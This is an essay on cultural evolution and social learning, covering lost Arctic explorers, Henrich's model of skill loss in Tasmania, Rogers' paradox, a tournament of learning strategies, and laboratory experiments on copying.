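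Some castaways did survive alone. Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor, lived alone on a Pacific island for more than four years from 1704. Ada Blackjack, an Iñupiaq seamstress who had never learned to hunt, went to Wrangel Island in the Arctic with four men in 1921. Three of the men left to get help and disappeared, and the fourth died. Blackjack taught herself to trap and shoot, and was alive when a ship came in August 1923. Both survivors had guns and metal tools that other people had made. Selkirk also had a mild climate and goats that earlier visitors had brought, and Blackjack could sew furs. Castaways who died alone usually left no record, so these cases are as unrepresentative as the failures.

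Bad leadership also contributed to the disaster at Cooper Creek. Burke turned the expedition into a race with a rival explorer, and he made the last stage of the journey to the creek without Aboriginal guides. He had planned to live on supplies, so he and his men began learning to find food only once they were weak.

Franklin's party may have been too big to live off the land. If each man needed a kilogram and a half of meat and fat a day, 129 men needed almost 200 kilograms. Boyd and colleagues describe King William Island as rich in animals, but in the same article they call the region harsh and unproductive even by Arctic standards, and say that the Inuit there lived in small groups. Even expert hunters might not have been able to feed so many extra people. Party size can't explain what happened at Cooper Creek, though, where three men starved near a camp of at least twenty people who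 had food to spare.

Neither group had long to learn. Wills wrote his last entry ten weeks after reaching the depot. Franklin's men had longer, but they had little need to hunt seals while the ships still had food. Henrich says any local adolescent could do what Burke and Wills couldn't, such as make traps and fishing hooks. But a local adolescent has also had more than ten years of practice, so the comparison doesn't show how much he learned from his elders and how much he learned by doing.

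Explorers who learned from local people are a better comparison, because they hadn't had that practice either. John Rae, a Scottish surgeon with the Hudson's Bay Company, learned from Indigenous people how to travel and live in the north. In the winter when ice first held Franklin's ships, he and about a dozen men lived at Repulse Bay, in the Arctic, largely on what they hunted and fished. Rae and Amundsen had smaller parties and planned better than Franklin, so instruction wasn't their only advantage. But they show that an outsider can learn from local people in a few years what he would be very unlikely to work out for himself in that time.

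### Who worked out how to live there

These cases support Patel's claim that a new hunter has to learn from people who already know how to hunt, but those people's knowledge may have come partly from trial and error.

Boyd and colleagues describe an invention that involved both imitation and experience. Hunters in West Greenland threw harpoons from their kayaks, but when they got guns, the kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help. He then attached a wooden plate to the stern, copying the rudders on European ships. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made worse copies of his plate and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to keep the kayak steady enough to shoot from, and over the next 50 years hunters improved them into the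 modern keel.

The hunters started with a boat they had copied and learned what worked by trying things out on the water. Even so, perfecting one part of it took half a century. The lost explorers died too soon to show whether anyone could invent a whole way of living in the Arctic in one lifetime, but this history makes it hard to believe that anyone could.

Suppose surviving in a place takes 100 discoveries, and each takes one person a year of trial and error. Someone working alone would need a century. Twenty people who divided the work and taught each other could finish in five years, but together they would still have done 100 years of experimenting. So individuals may have discovered every piece of this knowledge by trial and error, even if no one could have discovered all of it alone.

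Boyd's later work gives individuals a larger role than Henrich's slogan suggests. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people build virtual objects on computers and found that reasoning was important for producing innovations. Groups still made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Richerson and Boyd argue that individual learning matters most when an innovation is rare, because few people can be copied. They also argue that many people may turn to individual learning when their environment has recently changed.

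The first people to reach the Arctic had no local people to learn from. They presumably did better than Franklin's crew because they already knew how to live in places almost as cold. But some of what they knew would have stopped working as they moved. *Environment-induced changes in selective constraints on social learning*, a study of stone spear points from early North America, suggests that as people spread east into less familiar country, they copied less and experimented more.

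## Tasmania and the loss of skills in small populations

Knowledge that many people built up over a long time can also be lost. Aboriginal people walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when dry land connected the two. Rising seas flooded the route between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, isolating the islanders until Europeans arrived. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that they gradually lost some of their more difficult crafts during this time because each learner had too few people to learn from.

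Europeans once took the Tasmanians' few tools as a sign that they were primitive, and as late as 1977 the archaeologist Rhys Jones wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects this view. He assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so his explanation would apply to any people in the same position. Much of the written evidence comes from colonists, who described the Tasmanians while violence and disease were destroying their communities. The Tasmanians' descendants still live on the island.

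### What the Tasmanians stopped making

Henrich puts the Tasmanians' toolkit at about 24 items. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, such as boomerangs, sewn bark canoes and nets for fish and birds. This difference alone doesn't show that the Tasmanians lost anything, since the mainlanders could have invented some of the additional tools after the sea rose.

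The best evidence of loss comes from bone tools, which people in Tasmania were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

Fish bones disappear from the archaeological record at around the same time, after being common for thousands of years. Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were amazed to see Europeans catch fish and refused to eat any. Henrich thinks that people who had never seen anyone eat fish would naturally find it disgusting. But the disgust may have come first, in which case the Tasmanians stopped wanting fish before they forgot how to catch them. Another researcher, Bassett, has argued that the old fish bones came from the guts of seals, and that the Tasmanians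 may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop.

The evidence about clothing is less direct. Wear on some old bone tools suggests that people used them to make warm clothes. Later Tasmanians wore wallaby skins tied on with scraps, and spread grease or ochre on their bodies. Meanwhile their stone tools improved, becoming smaller and finer, so not all of their technology declined.

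### How a population can lose a skill

Henrich's explanation is a mathematical model. *N* people are learning a skill, such as making nets, and each tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. They typically fall short by an amount *α*, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Their results also vary, by an amount that depends on *β*, so a lucky few may become more skilled than the person they copied.

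Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Three things then affect average skill from one generation to the next:

- The best of *N* people is, on average, *β* ln *N* better than the average person, so copying her raises average skill by that much. (The natural logarithm, ln, grows slowly. Doubling *N* always adds about 0.69.)
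- The typical loss in copying lowers average skill by *α*.
- The long tail of good results raises the average by 0.577*β*.

Average skill therefore changes each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

and it rises only if

*N* > e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

If *α* is seven times *β*, the threshold is about 616 people. Each learner then has about one chance in 1,100 of surpassing the person she copies.

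| Learners | Chance that at least one surpasses the person they copied | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 24% | −0.72*β* |
| 616 | 43% | About 0 |
| 2,000 | 84% | +1.18*β* |

In the group of 300, usually nobody does as well as the best person of the previous generation, so the next learners copy someone less skilled. Somebody in the group of 2,000 usually does better than the previous best, and everyone then copies her.

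A simpler skill, for which *α* is only five times *β*, needs about 83 people. If a population fell from 2,000 to 300, it would lose the harder skill while still getting better at the simpler one. Henrich explains the Tasmanians' improving stone tools this way. The model also explains why a lost craft might not come back for thousands of years. Somebody may reinvent it, but each generation of pupils will do it a little worse than their teachers.

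Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women had different crafts, which gives about 800 people learning any given craft. With 800 learners, the model predicts the loss of any skill for which *α* is more than about 7.3 times *β*. But nobody knows the values of *α* and *β* for bone tools or warm clothes, and small changes in their ratio make a large difference. The model predicts loss below about 230 learners when *α*/*β* is 6, and below about 1,670 when it is 8. It shows that a small population could lose a skill in this way, but it can fit almost any history of loss if one is free to choose *α* and *β* afterwards.

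### Loss or choice

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the model doesn't fit even Tasmania. They think bone points are the only kind of artifact Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and passed on a rich collection of songs, dances and stories. Many of these were probably harder to learn than making a bone point, so on Henrich's account they should have disappeared first.

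Henrich and eight colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016), but left the details of the Tasmanian case for a separate paper. They added that critics should consider all the uses of the bone tools. If people used them to make warm clothes, the difficult skill may have been making the clothes, and they may have stopped making the tools once they had nothing to sew. This is possible but hard to check, because clothes rarely survive. The two sides also describe the canoes differently. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women often pulled along by swimming beside them.

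The Tasmanians may have given up some skills because they didn't need them. Archaeologists have suggested that seals and seabirds were a better source of food than fish, and that grease protected people from the weather better than clothes did. Henrich answers by comparing them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived farther from the equator and also hunted seals and birds. But they still fished with nets and barbed spears, and sewed skins into capes and leggings, which they greased. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

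This comparison is good evidence that such tools are useful on a cold coast. It is weaker evidence that population size explains the difference, because two places so far apart differ in many other ways.

### The Polar Inuit and the kayak

Other isolated peoples have lost useful technology. The first settlers of the Torres Islands, a remote group in the Pacific, must have arrived in good canoes. By the early twentieth century, according to Henrich, the islanders had only bamboo craft too flimsy for travel beyond their own islands. People in the nearby Banks Islands stopped making canoes, then gradually began again, though the new ones were cruder.

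Henrich and his colleagues also cite the Polar Inuit, a very small community in northwest Greenland. By the early nineteenth century they lacked kayaks, bows and arrows, and the pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. The usual explanation is that an epidemic had killed the older people who knew how to make them. In the 1860s a group of Inuit from Baffin Island reached the community and reintroduced these skills.

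The Polar Inuit are better evidence than the Tasmanians that people can lose a skill they would still find useful, because they took up the kayak again once somebody showed them how to make one. But Henrich's model describes a gradual decline, in which pupils fall a little short of their teachers. If an epidemic kills everyone who can build a kayak, the skill disappears at once, however well pupils could have learned it. Small populations are more vulnerable to both chance losses and incomplete copying, and Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) include both in what they call the "Tasmanian effect" in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*.

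### Counting tools

If Henrich is right, larger populations should generally have more complex tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) by counting the fishing tools that 10 island societies used around the time of early European contact, and the working parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever has 16.

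Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing tool, averaging 3.2 parts each. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, averaging 6.6 parts. Contact with other islands may have helped too. Yap had fewer than 5,000 people but a lot of contact, and it had 43 kinds of tool. Manus had 13,000 people and little contact, and it had 28. But the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people, a lot of contact and only 19 kinds.

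Ten societies is a small sample, and Hawaii's population is far larger than the rest. The correlation between the number of tools and the logarithm of population is 0.86 across all ten societies, but falls to 0.68 without Hawaii. The anthropologist Dwight Read, who has criticized Henrich's model for years, disputes the connection in Oceania, Tasmania and the Arctic in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012).

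Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 40 farming and herding groups (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013). Larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Collard is also one of Henrich's critics, because his own studies of hunter-gatherers gave a different result.

Among those hunter-gatherers, the environment seemed to matter more than population. *Tool use as adaptation* explains the risk hypothesis, which is that people make more elaborate tools where failing to get food is more dangerous. A hunter who may see only one seal all week has good reason to make a harpoon that won't let it escape. Vaesen and colleagues list eight studies that tested population against at least one other possible cause. Only two found that population mattered, while four found that only environmental risk did.

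In their reply, Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies used much the same data and that one contained no test. They also argue that these studies counted the wrong people, because the model depends on how many people learn from each other, which can be far more than live in one group. One study treated nine groups of Shoshone, in western North America, as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) reports that a male hunter-gatherer may see more than 300 men using tools in his lifetime, while a male chimpanzee sees about 20.

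This is a good reason not to treat the negative results as a refutation. It also means studies of connected hunter-gatherers can't support the theory unless somebody measures the connections. Islands and languages are better for testing it, because the sea limits contact between islands and people can't easily learn words from a language they don't speak. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of Polynesian languages in which larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster, a pattern that harsh weather can't easily explain.

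Population size and risk may both matter, as Henrich and colleagues accept. Contact with other groups may also compensate for a small population. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* describes a simulation in which groups could keep useful skills through hard times as long as they adopted them from distant groups at least as fast as they lost them.

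### Whether people copy the best

In Henrich's model, everyone copies the most skilled person, but Vaesen and colleagues point out that children in small-scale societies learn a great deal from their parents. If people copied only their parents, or only what most people did, a larger population would not be more skilled.

Henrich and colleagues reply that people often learn first from their parents and later from somebody better. Among the Aka of Central Africa, for example, boys and young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. Henrich's original paper also considered learning from parents. Under its formula, if learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, average skill changes *p* times as much as it would if they always copied the best person. Skills change more slowly, but the threshold stays at 616 people.

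That result holds only if children copy their parents without any average loss. If they lose as much as other learners do, the skill depends mainly on learners who copy the most skilled. If half of learners do so, the population may need to be up to twice as large, or about 1,230 people. Copying parents therefore doesn't remove the effect of population size, though it may change the size needed.

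The anthropologist Adrian Bell estimated *α* and *β* for a real skill by studying women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. According to Henrich and colleagues, his results suggest that the skill could plausibly decline if the teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and weavers were reconstructing it with the help of a tattered piece from a museum.

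Vaesen and colleagues also object that learners can improve on what they were taught by practicing. A population that has lost its best net-makers could make up for the loss by practicing more. And if its nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100, it has little reason to abandon them. Henrich and colleagues answer that some tools stop working altogether when one part is bad, so people who forget how to make a bowstring have no use for the rest of the bow.

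Both sides have a point, but about different tools. Practice probably protects a skill when a person can see the results and improve on them by herself. It helps less with a step she has never seen and has no reason to try.

### Group size in the laboratory

In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more if it worked. Larger groups made more improvements, while small groups were more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead.

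In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues let each learner see the work of either one person or five people from the previous "generation" of participants. In an image-editing task, skill improved over 10 generations when learners had five people to copy, but not when they had only one. Another experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots, and the skill declined faster when each learner had only one person to copy. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone who had seen the work of five people did better than everyone who had seen the work of only one.

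Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with paper planes. They tested 543 students, most of them in chains of eight generations. Each learner in a chain studied the planes of one, two or four predecessors before making one. Others worked alone and made eight planes in a row.

| Whose planes the student studied | Change in average flight distance, first to eighth plane or generation |
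|---|---|
| Only her own | +1.38 m |
| One predecessor's | +1.21 m |
| Two predecessors' | +0.22 m |
| Four predecessors' | −0.23 m |

The last two changes were not statistically reliable. Larger groups produced better planes to copy in the first generation, as Henrich's model predicts, but later learners did not take advantage of them.

The likely reason is that Fay's students had to study every plane, including the bad ones. With more planes to remember, they copied each one less accurately. In the experiments by Derex and Muthukrishna, learners could see who had done best and concentrate on that person's work. More people therefore seem to help only if a learner can tell whom to copy and ignore the rest. A young net-maker can often do this, because she can see whose nets catch the most fish.

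The students who worked alone did about as well as the best chains, but they each made eight planes, while nobody in a chain made more than one. A paper plane is also simple enough for one person to improve in a few tries, unlike a kayak. Both points weaken the support Sutton might draw from this result.

### Where improvements come from

In Henrich's model, a population of perfect copiers would neither lose nor improve a skill, because *α* and *β* would both be zero. All improvement comes from learners who end up doing something different from the person they copied. Henrich attributes much of human technological progress to "lucky errors and occasional experiments" that other people then copy. He thinks the average learner alone adds little to a complex craft, because earlier generations have already made the easy improvements.

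This supports Sutton's view that a population would stop improving if it only copied. It doesn't support the stronger claim that new knowledge has to come from people deliberately testing things. A pupil who carves a barb at the wrong angle and happens to catch more fish has improved the spear as much as one who planned the change. Either way, the improvement lasts only if others notice and copy it. Patel suggested that this slow process is like reinforcement learning. If so, copying is the part of it that preserves improvements.

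Copying the best can also hinder improvement, because if everyone learns from the same person, other methods disappear, including any that might have led to something better. In 2016 Derex and Boyd tested this with a computer game in which players combined ingredients into remedies. The best remedies required combining the results of two separate lines of development. In groups where everyone could see everyone else's work, players soon copied the same successful recipe. Groups of the same size split into partly separate subgroups kept more recipes in use, and some found complex remedies that the fully connected groups never did.

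Some separation between groups can therefore help people find something new, as long as they eventually share it. The Polar Inuit got the kayak back because people from Baffin Island had kept making it. The Tasmanians had nobody outside the island to learn from for about ten thousand years.

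## Why a population of copiers needs people who learn for themselves

Henrich's model assumes that the best net-maker of one generation is still worth copying in the next, which may not be true if conditions change. If the fish move to deeper water, her nets stop working, and so do the nets of everyone who copied her. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) found that copying can become very common in a changing environment without making anyone better off.

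### Rogers' paradox

Many of Rogers' fellow anthropologists assumed that if natural selection gave people the ability to learn from each other, this ability must help them survive and reproduce. To test the assumption, he imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose members learn in one of two ways.

In a slightly simplified version of his model, only one way of getting food works at any given time. In each generation there is a chance *u* that conditions change and the old way stops working. Individual learners always find out what works now, but doing so takes time and can be dangerous. A rat that samples an unfamiliar food, for example, is sometimes poisoned. If the right behavior gives a benefit *b*, and the time and danger of finding it reduce that benefit by *c*, individual learners get *b* − *c*. Copiers avoid this loss by doing whatever a randomly chosen member of the previous generation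 did. They get *bq* on average, where *q* is the chance that the copied behavior still works.

Suppose a share *p* of the population are copiers. A new copier has a 1 − *p* chance of copying an individual learner, who was certainly right at the time, and a *p* chance of copying another copier, who was right with probability *q*. Either way, the behavior still works only if conditions haven't changed since. In the long run, therefore,

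*q* = (1 − *u*)[(1 − *p*) + *pq*],

which rearranges to

*q* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

The table shows what each kind of snerdwump earns if *b* is 1, *c* is 0.4 and *u* is 0.1.

| Share who copy | A copier earns | An individual learner earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 83% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

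The first copiers do very well because nearly everyone they could copy has recently found out what works. Natural selection favors whoever earns more, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. The population settles at about 83% copiers, where everyone earns 0.6. Everyone would earn the same 0.6 if nobody copied, a result biologists call Rogers' paradox.

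The population would be best off with slightly more than half its members copying. But copying would keep spreading from there, because a copier would earn about 0.8 and an individual learner only 0.6. If change is slower, with *u* at 0.01, copiers settle at about 98% and everyone still earns 0.6. As long as some members always learn for themselves and earn *b* − *c*, copying spreads until copiers earn no more than that.

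Rogers thought human culture obviously helped people live in new places, so he reasoned that his model must have left out whatever makes culture useful. He listed some possible omissions. His snerdwumps don't prefer to copy successful individuals, as Henrich's learners do, or favor useful behaviors. They also never improve on what they copy or choose how to learn based on how good the available information is.

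He also expected the model to fit some skills better than others. The foods worth gathering may change too quickly for tradition to be a reliable guide, so people should judge foods for themselves. Hunting techniques go out of date slowly and are hard to work out alone, so people should mostly copy them, as Patel's young seal hunter does.

### Checking what you copy

In 1995 Boyd and Richerson showed that the paradox doesn't depend on the details of Rogers' model. If copying only saves people the effort of learning for themselves, it doesn't raise the population's average fitness, but it can if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate.

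One way to do this is to copy first, see whether the copied behavior works, and learn alone only if it doesn't. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, analyzed this strategy. Suppose that everyone follows it and that checking is free. Everyone ends up doing something that works, so the next generation's copies fail only if conditions have just changed. With the same numbers as before, nine people in ten copy something that works and earn 1. The tenth has to learn alone and earns 0.6. The average is

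1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96,

compared with 0.6 for a population of individual learners.

Both Patel and Sutton could find support in this result. Nine-tenths of the population's behavior at any time is copied from the previous generation, and people are much better off for it. But everyone has to be able to notice when a copied method fails and find a new one, or the population ends up with methods that no longer work.

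Enquist and colleagues found that other strategies can't displace copying and checking unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying carries a much larger penalty than learning alone. Copying and checking can also work when individual learners often fail. *Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives an example in which individual learning succeeds only half the time and earns 0.3 on average. By its formula, the first person to copy and check would earn about 0.60, and if everyone did so, each would earn about 0.85. Unlike Rogers' copiers, who do worse as they become more common, these learners do better, because more of the people they might copy have already found something that works.

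Free checking is a strong assumption, though. Suppose checking whether a copied behavior works reduces a learner's earnings by *k*. If everyone checks, they earn 0.96 − *k*, while someone who copies without checking earns 0.9. So if *k* is more than 0.06, a learner does better by skipping the check and relying on everyone else's. Checking helps only when the copied behavior has failed, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, and the learner can then earn 0.6. More people therefore stop checking until 0.6(1 − *q*) = *k*, at which point everyone earns 1 − *k*/0.6.

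| Cost of checking | Share who check | Everyone earns | If all checked, everyone would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.06 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.12 | 44% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.18 | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.24 | 17% | 0.60 | 0.72 |

When checking lowers a person's payoff by 0.24, the paradox returns. Everyone would still be better off if they all checked, but too many people rely on others to do it.

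Some copied practices are much easier to check than others. A hunter can test a copied harpoon in a few days on the ice, but a cook can't easily test a copied recipe for bitter manioc, because the harm from a bad one takes years to appear. Checking is very easy in programming contests, where a score shows who is leading. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that every entry after a contest's first reused at least one line from an earlier one, and that half of all entries closely resembled the current leader's. Only 3.8% consisted of at least half new lines. These contestants copied most of what they submitted, but the best program kept changing because they also tried changes of their own.

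People now also learn from AI systems that have learned from people. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added such a system to a simulation of 1,000 people. The AI's chance of being right was the average for the whole population, and anyone could consult it without penalty. In the long run, people were right no more often than if they had all learned alone. Withholding the AI whenever people would do better alone made them use it less but didn't raise the average. The average rose when people checked the AI's answers and worked things out for themselves if it was wrong. Letting the AI learn directly from the world, as Silver and Sutton want, also helped if the penalty for doing so was small and it usually got things right. Collins and colleagues then assumed that each use of the AI made a person 10% worse at learning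 alone. This left people who checked its answers worse off than before, unless they could also copy each other. A real language model can combine things that no one person knows, rather than simply averaging its users, so these simulations can't predict what AI will do to human knowledge.

### A tournament of learning strategies

Rogers compared only two ways of learning, and Enquist and colleagues added one more. Rendell, Boyd and other researchers held a tournament to compare many more, described in *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010). They offered €10,000 for the best strategy and received 104 entries.

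Each strategy controlled simulated agents in a world with 100 possible behaviors. Most behaviors had low payoffs, a few had high ones, and any payoff could change without warning. In each round, an agent could learn the exact payoff of a random new behavior, watch another agent and roughly estimate the payoff of what that agent was doing, or use a behavior it already knew. Agents earned payoffs only when they used a behavior. Those that earned more had more offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

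Copying took one round, the same as learning for oneself. In the first stage of the tournament, 53% of attempts to copy added no new behavior, mostly because the agent already knew the behavior it saw. Yet strategies that did more of their learning by copying tended to do better. The winner, "discountmachine", by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by copying. When the researchers altered it to learn only for itself, it came last among the ten finalists.

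Copying paid because other agents had already filtered what there was to copy. An agent that knows several behaviors uses the best of them, so that is the one others see. If payoffs follow the distribution used in the tournament and average 1, the best of *k* behaviors pays

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*

on average. A random new behavior therefore pays 1 on average, while one copied from an agent that knows three pays 1.83. When the organizers removed this filtering, copying did badly. The agents had no way to tell each other apart, so the advantage didn't depend on knowing whom to copy. A child who can tell which adults are usually right might gain even more.

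The best strategies also spent few rounds learning, and did it mostly when payoffs had dropped, which suggested that conditions had changed. The top two trusted old information less. If a behavior paid *w* when the agent last learned about it, *i* rounds ago, and the average behavior pays *m*, they expected it to pay

*w*(1 − *u*)^*i* + *m*[1 − (1 − *u*)^*i*]

now, where *u* is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round. Suppose a behavior paid 10 twenty rounds ago and the average is 2. If payoffs have a 1% chance of changing each round, the estimate is about 8.5. If they have a 10% chance, it is about 3.

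Among the finalists, the higher a strategy ranked, the less its agents tended to earn when every agent used it. Rendell calls this a parasitic effect, because heavy copiers did well by using what other agents had found out.

Populations that only copied got new behaviors by mistake, when an agent trying to copy one behavior occasionally picked up a different one at random. Without these mistakes, populations of pure copiers couldn't keep their earnings high. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, report that removing the mistakes reversed the relationship between copying and average earnings, so populations that copied more earned less. Discountmachine still won without the mistakes, but only because it was competing against strategies that did some exploring themselves.

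The tournament probably makes copying mistakes look more useful than they usually are, because a miscopied behavior in it was about as likely to be good as any other untried one. In real life, someone who miscopies a kayak is much more likely to end up with a bad kayak than with a different useful boat.

### Designing virtual arrowheads

Experiments have often found that many people copy too little for their own good, the opposite of what Rogers' model might suggest. Some of the best evidence comes from a computer game that the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi and colleagues have used since 2008. Players design an arrowhead by choosing its height, width, thickness, shape and color, then test it on a virtual hunt that earns up to about 1,000 calories. They have 30 hunts in a season to improve the design.

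An arrowhead's height, width and thickness each have two good values, one better than the other. This makes eight designs that no small change can improve, and one of them is the best. Players who learn only by trial and error tend to get stuck on one of the other seven. Players who can also copy a more successful person's arrowhead can jump to a better design. When the researchers gave the game only one good design, this advantage disappeared, because people could find that design by making one small improvement after another.

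Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, made the good designs harder to find. In one version of the game, players' scores rose as they approached a good value. In the other, most near misses scored no better than wild guesses. For the same reason, children find it hard to think of bending a pipe cleaner into a hook.

Of 80 students in Birmingham, 20 had to learn alone and 60 could also copy. On the last hunt of a season, those learning alone scored 119 calories less in the harder version than in the easier one. Those who could copy outscored them by 162 calories in the easier version and by 231 in the harder one. Players who copied more tended to earn more, yet those who could copy did so on only 25% of hunts in the easier version and 31% in the harder one. The difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

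People copy more in some places than in others. In *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues, 2015), 292 students played the game in Britain, Hong Kong and Chaozhou, a city in mainland China. In the first two seasons, the odds that a student in Chaozhou would copy were more than twice those for a British student. Students in Hong Kong and Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain copied about as often as the British did. In a third season, the best design changed three times without warning. Every group except the Chaozhou students copied more in that season, although theory suggests that people should copy less when conditions change.

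Cultural differences like these suggest that people learn how much to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that a general process of learning from reward can explain many of the ways people choose whom to copy, such as following the majority or the most successful person. Sutton would probably welcome this explanation, because it makes trial and error part of how people learn to imitate.

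Adults copy useless steps on a puzzle box but ignore a better arrowhead. This may be because a person facing an unfamiliar box has no method of her own, while someone playing the arrowhead game always has a design she can keep improving.

These two arrowhead studies show how useful copying is to someone with good examples, but they don't test Rogers' paradox. Mesoudi and colleagues had separate groups of players learn alone and provide the designs to copy, while Acerbi and colleagues set up a computer program so that one of its five players always found the best design. Copying therefore couldn't reduce the supply of new designs. In an ordinary group, a player who works alone may lose points but find something that others can use.

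Researchers have also tested whether people explore less when they can rely on others to do it. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence as mixed, though several experiments have found that people explore less in groups.

### How capable learners need to be

Copying should be most useful to animals that are bad at learning for themselves. But in a species of bad learners, the others will have little worth copying. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) uses simulations to find out which effect matters more.

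His agents have to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones by features such as the cap's color and whether it has spots. A rule they don't know determines which kinds are safe. An agent that eats a mushroom finds out whether it was safe, and one that eats too many bad ones dies. Each time, an agent notices only some of the features, and its capacity is the number it notices on average. Some agents also learn from others. In one version they copy another agent's decision to eat or discard a mushroom, and in the other they treat that agent's best guess as evidence about the rule.

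In both versions, natural selection favored social learning most when agents had moderate capacity relative to the difficulty of their environment. Agents that noticed very little guessed so poorly that nobody gained much by following them, while those that noticed nearly everything could work out the rule without help.

Learning from others was sometimes harmful. An agent that copied a bad decision suffered once, but an agent that took a bad guess as evidence could go on misjudging other mushrooms. Agents that only copied decisions, however, added no information for others to use, a drawback that resembled Rogers' paradox.

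Capacity also affected whom it was best to learn from. When capacity was low, a few agents got lucky and knew much more than the rest, so following the most successful one worked better than following the majority. When capacity was high, most agents were usually right, and following the majority protected better against one agent's mistakes.

These results complicate Henrich's claim that people owe their success to culture rather than intelligence. In the simulations, agents needed some ability to learn for themselves before they could gain much from each other.

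Humans are hard to fit to the model because they are both very capable and heavily dependent on others. Taylor-Davies suggests that culture keeps giving people more complicated things to learn, so their capacity is only moderate compared with what they need to know. That is plausible for people who hunt seals or make semiconductors, but his simulations didn't include an environment that grows more complicated as its inhabitants learn. Without an independent way to measure capacity against difficulty, the same explanation could fit any species that copies a lot.

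## Whether technology improves without being understood

Greenland hunters hid their kayaks' wooden plates below the waterline to avoid embarrassment, which also made the kayaks steadier. Henrich and Boyd think a lot of technology improved in this way, through small changes that people kept because they worked, often without knowing why. Other researchers think people could hardly have made such changes, or even copied them, without some understanding of how objects act on one another.

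### A wheel with four weights

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on whether people have to understand a device better to improve it. A wheel with four spokes rolled on its axle down a sloping track about a meter long. Each spoke held a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. French university students chose the positions on a computer, and an experimenter then set up the real wheel and released it.

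The students formed 14 chains of five, and each student had five attempts. Everyone after the first student in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Students earned more money for faster wheels.

A wheel speeds up more easily when its weights are close to the axle, because a weight's resistance to turning grows with the square of its distance from it. A weight in the outermost position, about 37 centimeters out, resists about 33 times as much as one in the innermost, at 6.5 centimeters. A wheel also gets a better start if its center of mass is above the axle and a little downhill of it. Moving a weight outward to shift the center of mass makes the wheel harder to turn, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between a good start and low resistance.

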